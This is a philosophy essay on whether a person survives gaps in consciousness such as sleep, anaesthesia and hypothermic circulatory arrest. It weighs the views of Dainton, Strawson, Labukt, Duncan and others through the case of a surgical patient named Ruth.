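Peter remembers his own past because his brain stored it. If someone had swapped the two men's stored memories overnight, each would have remembered the other's past just as confidently. James might not object to this. David Wiggins's *Locke, Butler and the Stream of Consciousness* (1976) quotes him describing personal identity as a name for the practical fact that new experiences look back on old ones, "find them warm" and claim them. The frightened patient thinks identity involves more than that, because a replacement would find Ruth's memories warm too.

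### Subjects as capacities for experience

In *The Phenomenal Self* (2008), Dainton agrees with the frightened patient that a person goes wherever their stream of consciousness goes. When it is unclear whether someone would survive a change, he and Bayne use felt continuity as a guide, as in the chocolate example.

Continuity of experience can't show whether a subject survives a period without experience, because nothing flows across the gap. Philosophers call this the bridge problem. Dainton's solution starts from sleep, which regularly interrupts our streams of consciousness. *The Phenomenal Self*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that because we don't think a new person wakes up each morning, he concludes that a subject must be more than an uninterrupted stream. He proposes that a subject is a being with the capacity to have experiences, whether or not it is having any.

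Dainton then has to say which capacities belong to the same subject without assuming who the subject is. He calls experiences co-conscious when they are experienced together, as the taste of chocolate and the sound of rain can be. Two capacities belong to one subject if they would have produced co-conscious experiences had both been active. Capacities at successive moments are connected in the same way, and a chain of these connections can span a lifetime. While Ruth sleeps at home, her brain could at any moment produce an experience that would flow on from one it could have produced just before. This chain continues all night even though no experience does, so Ruth continues to exist.

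Labukt doubts that an unused capacity matters as much as actual experience. He imagines aliens replacing every neuron responsible for your consciousness with a perfect copy, one at a time, over ten seconds. If you are tasting chocolate throughout, you seem to survive, but if you are under anaesthetic, the procedure seems much more like destroying the mechanism and building another. Dainton has to give the same answer in both cases, because the chain of capacities is equally unbroken. Labukt thinks the mere possibility of experience is not enough for a person to survive the replacement. His objection is weaker in Ruth's case, because she keeps the same neurons throughout her operation.

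In 2011, Johan Gustafsson proposed another way that one stream could continue across a gap. He thinks the last experience before the gap and the first one after it can be co-conscious, as if the gap had not occurred. Labukt accepts that this is possible, but notes that Gustafsson supports it with only a few people's reports of how waking felt to them. Conflicting reports wouldn't refute it, because someone who seems to start afresh on waking may just have forgotten the dream that came before.

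Ruth is a difficult case for Gustafsson's view. Her last experience before the gap is drifting off in the anaesthetic room, and her first afterwards is probably a confused moment in intensive care. In ordinary sleep, continuing brain activity might preserve some trace of the last thought, but in deep cold that trace would have to survive as a stored memory, which is not a continuation of the original experience.

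### Short-lived subjects

Galen Strawson accepts that a subject ends when experience stops, and he thinks this happens all the time. Philosophy Now's *The Subject of Experience by Galen Strawson* sets out his different uses of the word "subject". In the "thick" sense, a subject is a whole human being or other animal. In what he calls the traditional inner sense, it is a lasting presence somewhere inside. In the "thin" sense, which matters most to him, it exists only while an experience lasts.

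*The I in Me*, a review by the philosopher Thomas Nagel in the London Review of Books, explains that Strawson allows a subject to last for as long as one experience holds together, since even hearing a word takes a moment. According to *On the temporal continuity of human consciousness*, Strawson finds that his own consciousness comes in pulses separated by moments of complete unconsciousness, and he regards the feeling of flow as an illusion. Labukt reports that on this view a self is unlikely to last even a second.

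If Strawson is right, the subject who lay down on Ruth's operating table ceased to exist long before the anaesthetist finished the injection. Extracts from *The I in Me* show that he also accepts that the whole human being lasts in the ordinary way, so Ruth the human being wakes up after surgery. A patient who adopts this view has no special reason to fear the operation, because thin subjects end just as often while she reads in the waiting room.

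Strawson's description of his own mind is not strong evidence about other people's. James looked inward and found a stream, and there is no obvious way to tell whose observation was more accurate. Rashbrook-Cooper (2016), in *The stream of consciousness*, criticises the idea that being like a stream means having no gaps, partly because the stream might then turn out to be an illusion. If consciousness can be like a stream and still have gaps, the replacement argument needs another reason to conclude that a pause starts a new stream.

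Reductionists about persons, including Parfit, hold that a person's continued existence consists in more basic links, which Gustafsson notes could be psychological, physical or experiential. They can treat the question of whether Ruth has one stream or two as a choice about how to describe facts we already know, like Parfit's question of whether a revived club is the old one.

A patient in pain who asks whether the soreness in intensive care next week will be hers expects a yes or a no, and she might find "it depends how you count" evasive. Much of the dispute is about whether her question must have an answer beyond the facts about her brain and mind. Reductionists think we expect such an answer only because the physical and mental links between a person's earlier and later states always hold together in daily life.

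### What sleep and anaesthesia can settle

Most people think they survive dreamless sleep. Duncan (2019), in *A new argument for the phenomenal approach to personal persistence*, offers as proof, "I took a nap today and made it through." Most people also think they survive general anaesthesia. If experience stops in both and neither ends us, then a stop in experience, including one caused by hypothermic arrest, does not by itself end a subject.

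One weakness of the comparison with sleep is that dreamless sleep may include some very simple kind of experience, in which case there is no gap to survive. The philosopher Evan Thompson draws on Indian discussions of sleep to argue that scientists need a finer classification of sleep states. Philosophers of the Advaita Vedanta school argued that someone who wakes and says "I slept well and knew nothing" is remembering an experience of deep sleep. Their opponents in the Nyaya school replied that the sleeper infers this afterwards from feeling rested. Locke would have been sceptical of the Advaita view. He thought that if a man wakes from sound sleep and is not conscious of having thought anything, nobody else can tell him what he was thinking.

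Anaesthesia is a better comparison, because it happens to Ruth herself. She probably stopped having experiences within a minute or so of the injection, while her brain was still warm, electrically active and well supplied with blood. If a subject ends when experience stops, the anaesthetic ended Ruth before the cold could. Anaesthesia would also end a patient having a hip replaced at normal body temperature. An opponent who thinks the cold is different has to argue that losing the brain's electrical activity matters in a way that losing experience does not.

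A sleeper's brain still controls breathing, responds to noises and stays ready to wake. But if the sleeper is having no experience, this activity isn't part of any stream of consciousness. An opponent who says that the activity keeps the subject in existence has abandoned the theory that a subject lasts only as long as its stream for the theory that it lasts as long as its brain is active. The new theory needs its own defence. The chocolate example doesn't support it, because that example depends on the continuing taste seeming important, whatever the neurons are doing.

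The theory also gives strange results when brain activity comes and goes. In burst suppression, an anaesthetised patient's EEG may be nearly flat for several seconds between bursts. If each silence ended a subject, one operation might involve many subjects, none of whom had any experience. A defender of the theory could reply that some neurons stay active between bursts, or that only a long silence matters. But some neurons may also stay active in a cold patient with a flat EEG, and it is hard to see why a subject should survive five seconds of silence but not forty minutes.

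A better reply is that brain activity matters because it makes experience possible. A sleeping brain could produce an experience now, but perhaps a cold, silent one could not. In that case, Ruth would lack the capacity that preserves a sleeper's stream of consciousness through the night.

### What a capacity is when neurons cannot fire

Duncan says that someone has the capacity for consciousness if, given their parts and how those parts are related, appropriate stimulation would make them conscious. A splash of cold water and CPR both count as appropriate stimulation. The stimulus must not add or remove any of the parts directly responsible for consciousness, or rearrange them beyond the small changes that any stimulation causes.

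Rewarming seems to meet this condition. Warm blood brings heat, oxygen and fuel, and the neurons keep their positions and connections. Small changes at the synapses are probably by-products, like those a loud alarm clock causes. A vitrified brain would be a more doubtful case, because experimenters have to replace much of its water with antifreeze and then put the water back. If that water is one of the parts directly responsible for consciousness, reviving the brain would involve more than stimulation.

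Duncan considers a woman, Aurora, whose injured brain loses the capacity for consciousness and then heals. His account implies that the person who wakes is not Aurora. He accepts this, though he explains how others could amend the account to avoid it. Anna Bågenholm woke ten days after her accident. If her brain was too badly disturbed to produce experience for some of that time, Duncan would have to say that the woman who was angry with her rescuers was not the person they had rescued. That is hard to believe, and it would be odd if her identity depended on whether her brain had been that badly disturbed, which nobody recorded.

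Dainton and Bayne avoid this result by adding a second-order capacity. A brain has one if it can't produce experience now but would regain the ability if left to itself under normal conditions. This covers a brain that heals on its own, but not Ruth's, because she would die if her surgeons left her to herself. A hibernating ground squirrel would pass because it rewarms without help. Labukt argues that outside help shouldn't matter. He imagines a surgeon who, while removing your tonsils, gives you a drug that slightly disrupts the brain structures responsible for consciousness, then quickly gives you a second drug that reverses the change. You wake on schedule with exactly the same brain. It seems absurd to say that you died because the surgeon supplied the second drug, but would have survived if your brain had made it.

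Dainton also suggests that a "defective" capacity might be enough. A brain has one if fairly minor alterations would let it produce experience. The table applies these definitions to some states that people and animals have been in.

| State | Detectable brain activity | What would restore experience | Kind of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamless sleep | Continuous | A loud noise | Ordinary |
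| General anaesthesia | Usually continuous | The drug wearing off | Ordinary, if the drug only blocks it |
| Hibernation | Very little | The animal warming itself | At least second-order |
| Circulatory arrest at 18 °C | None | Warm, oxygenated blood from a machine | At least defective |
| Vitrification | None | Nothing yet, for a whole brain | Defective at most |

The entry for anaesthesia depends heavily on the choice of words. Shaking won't wake a deeply anaesthetised patient, so in one sense her brain can't produce experience either. Labukt and others say that her capacity is intact and that the drug merely prevents anything from triggering it. But someone who says this about propofol could say the same about cold, which also interferes with neurons temporarily.

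On the other hand, cold can take away an ability altogether. A rubber ball in liquid nitrogen doesn't bounce, and it would be strange to say that the cold is only hiding its bounciness. The ball has kept the structure that will make it bounce at room temperature. A brain at 0 °C, whose neurons can't fire, is probably similar. At 18 °C the neurons may still be able to fire, but most of their signals fail to cross the synapses.

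If "capacity" means readiness, Ruth probably loses it for a time, but if it means having the right structure, she keeps it throughout. The structural sense seems to be what matters for survival. When the ball warms up and bounces, nobody wonders whether it is the same ball or has the same bounciness. Anyone who thinks survival depends on readiness would have to explain why the same question is serious for Ruth.

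Even the structural sense has no sharp lower limit. Labukt imagines that a surgeon damages your brain until it is only a little closer to producing consciousness than your liver is, and that a machine then puts every atom back. Dainton's theory implies that you do not survive this, but Labukt is inclined to think you do. Dainton admits there will be many borderline cases and counts this against his theory. Ruth is far from the border, but a patient whose cells have begun to swell and break down might be close to it.

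### Why waking testimony cannot decide

Ruth's own report that she is the same person would not show that she is, because a new subject with her brain and memories would say so too, as would a perfect duplicate.

In terms of probability, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of how likely each makes it:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of these words if Ruth continues ÷ chance of these words if she is replaced)

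The two probabilities are equal, so their ratio is 1 and the patient's testimony doesn't change the odds. Testimony from a thousand patients wouldn't change them either. Testimony is good evidence about other things, such as memory. A patient who can't name her husband has probably lost some memory, because we would not expect that if her memory were intact.

The patient's private conviction is no better as evidence than her words. Jacobs's *Towards a Phenomenological Account of Personal Identity* begins with Reid's remark that philosophy can't weaken our conviction of our own identity "without first producing some degree of insanity". Even if Reid is right, a replacement would be just as convinced. David Velleman suggests why in *So It Goes*, where he argues that the idea of a lasting self arises from the way we experience and remember things. Ruth's memory of the anaesthetic room shows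 it from where she was lying, so anyone who has that memory will seem to remember being there.

These limits apply to much more than profound hypothermia. Your memory of breakfast would seem the same if a new subject had taken over your brain at noon. Duncan thinks we can know more over very short periods. Thinking "2 + 2 = 4" takes time, and he argues that you can be certain you were there for all of it. Labukt is willing to accept that we are directly aware of an experience that lasts for a moment, but doubts that we are directly aware that a single person had all of it. Even if Duncan is right, this certainty lasts only as long as the thought, so it doesn't cover a night's sleep, let alone an arrest.

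### Simplicity, other cases and practical concern

Without useful testimony, we have to choose between continuation and replacement on other grounds. Continuation is simpler if a subject is something over and above the brain and its experiences, because replacement would then require one subject to vanish and another to appear without leaving any physical sign. We could not tell from the record of the operation whether this happened when the anaesthetic took effect, when the EEG went flat or when the pump stopped. But simplicity is no argument against Strawson, who does not believe that anything extra appears or vanishes. He just uses the word "subject" for something that lasts only as long as an experience.

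The best evidence we have is probably how well each view fits other cases. Someone who thinks that Ruth was replaced must either say the same about every patient who has had a general anaesthetic, and probably about every dreamless sleeper, or find a relevant difference in profound hypothermia. The brain's silence is probably not that difference, since it adds nothing to the absence of experience, and the structure that experience needs is still there. Very few people can believe that sleep ends us too, though the view is consistent. Wiley (2019), in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, a self-published essay on copying minds into computers, adds that people don't treat patients as replacements after medical events that should have broken the stream. This is true, but families would treat a replacement the same way, so their behaviour mainly shows what people believe.

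People's concern for their own future also favours continuation, though less strongly than it first seems to. Suppose the anaesthetist tells Ruth that whoever wakes will be in severe pain unless she arranges extra pain relief now. If she believed in replacement, she should feel about this pain as she would about a stranger's, but almost anyone would feel a more personal alarm. Evolution could explain that alarm whether or not it is justified, because animals that didn't care what happened to them after a sleep would have left few descendants.

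People care about more than felt continuity. Gottlieb (2021), in *Persistence Without Personhood*, argues that a continuous stream of consciousness is not enough for someone to survive as the same person. Stokes (2014), in *Crossing the bridge*, suggests that Dainton and Strawson both face problems because they assume that the identity we feel and the identity a theory defines must concern the same thing. If Stokes is right, Ruth can truthfully say she feels distant from the woman who will wake in intensive care without implying that they are two people.

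The frightened patient still has to decide whether to have the operation. If she refuses, her aneurysm may burst. And if a gap in experience would end her, refusing would not save her, because she would still fall asleep that night.
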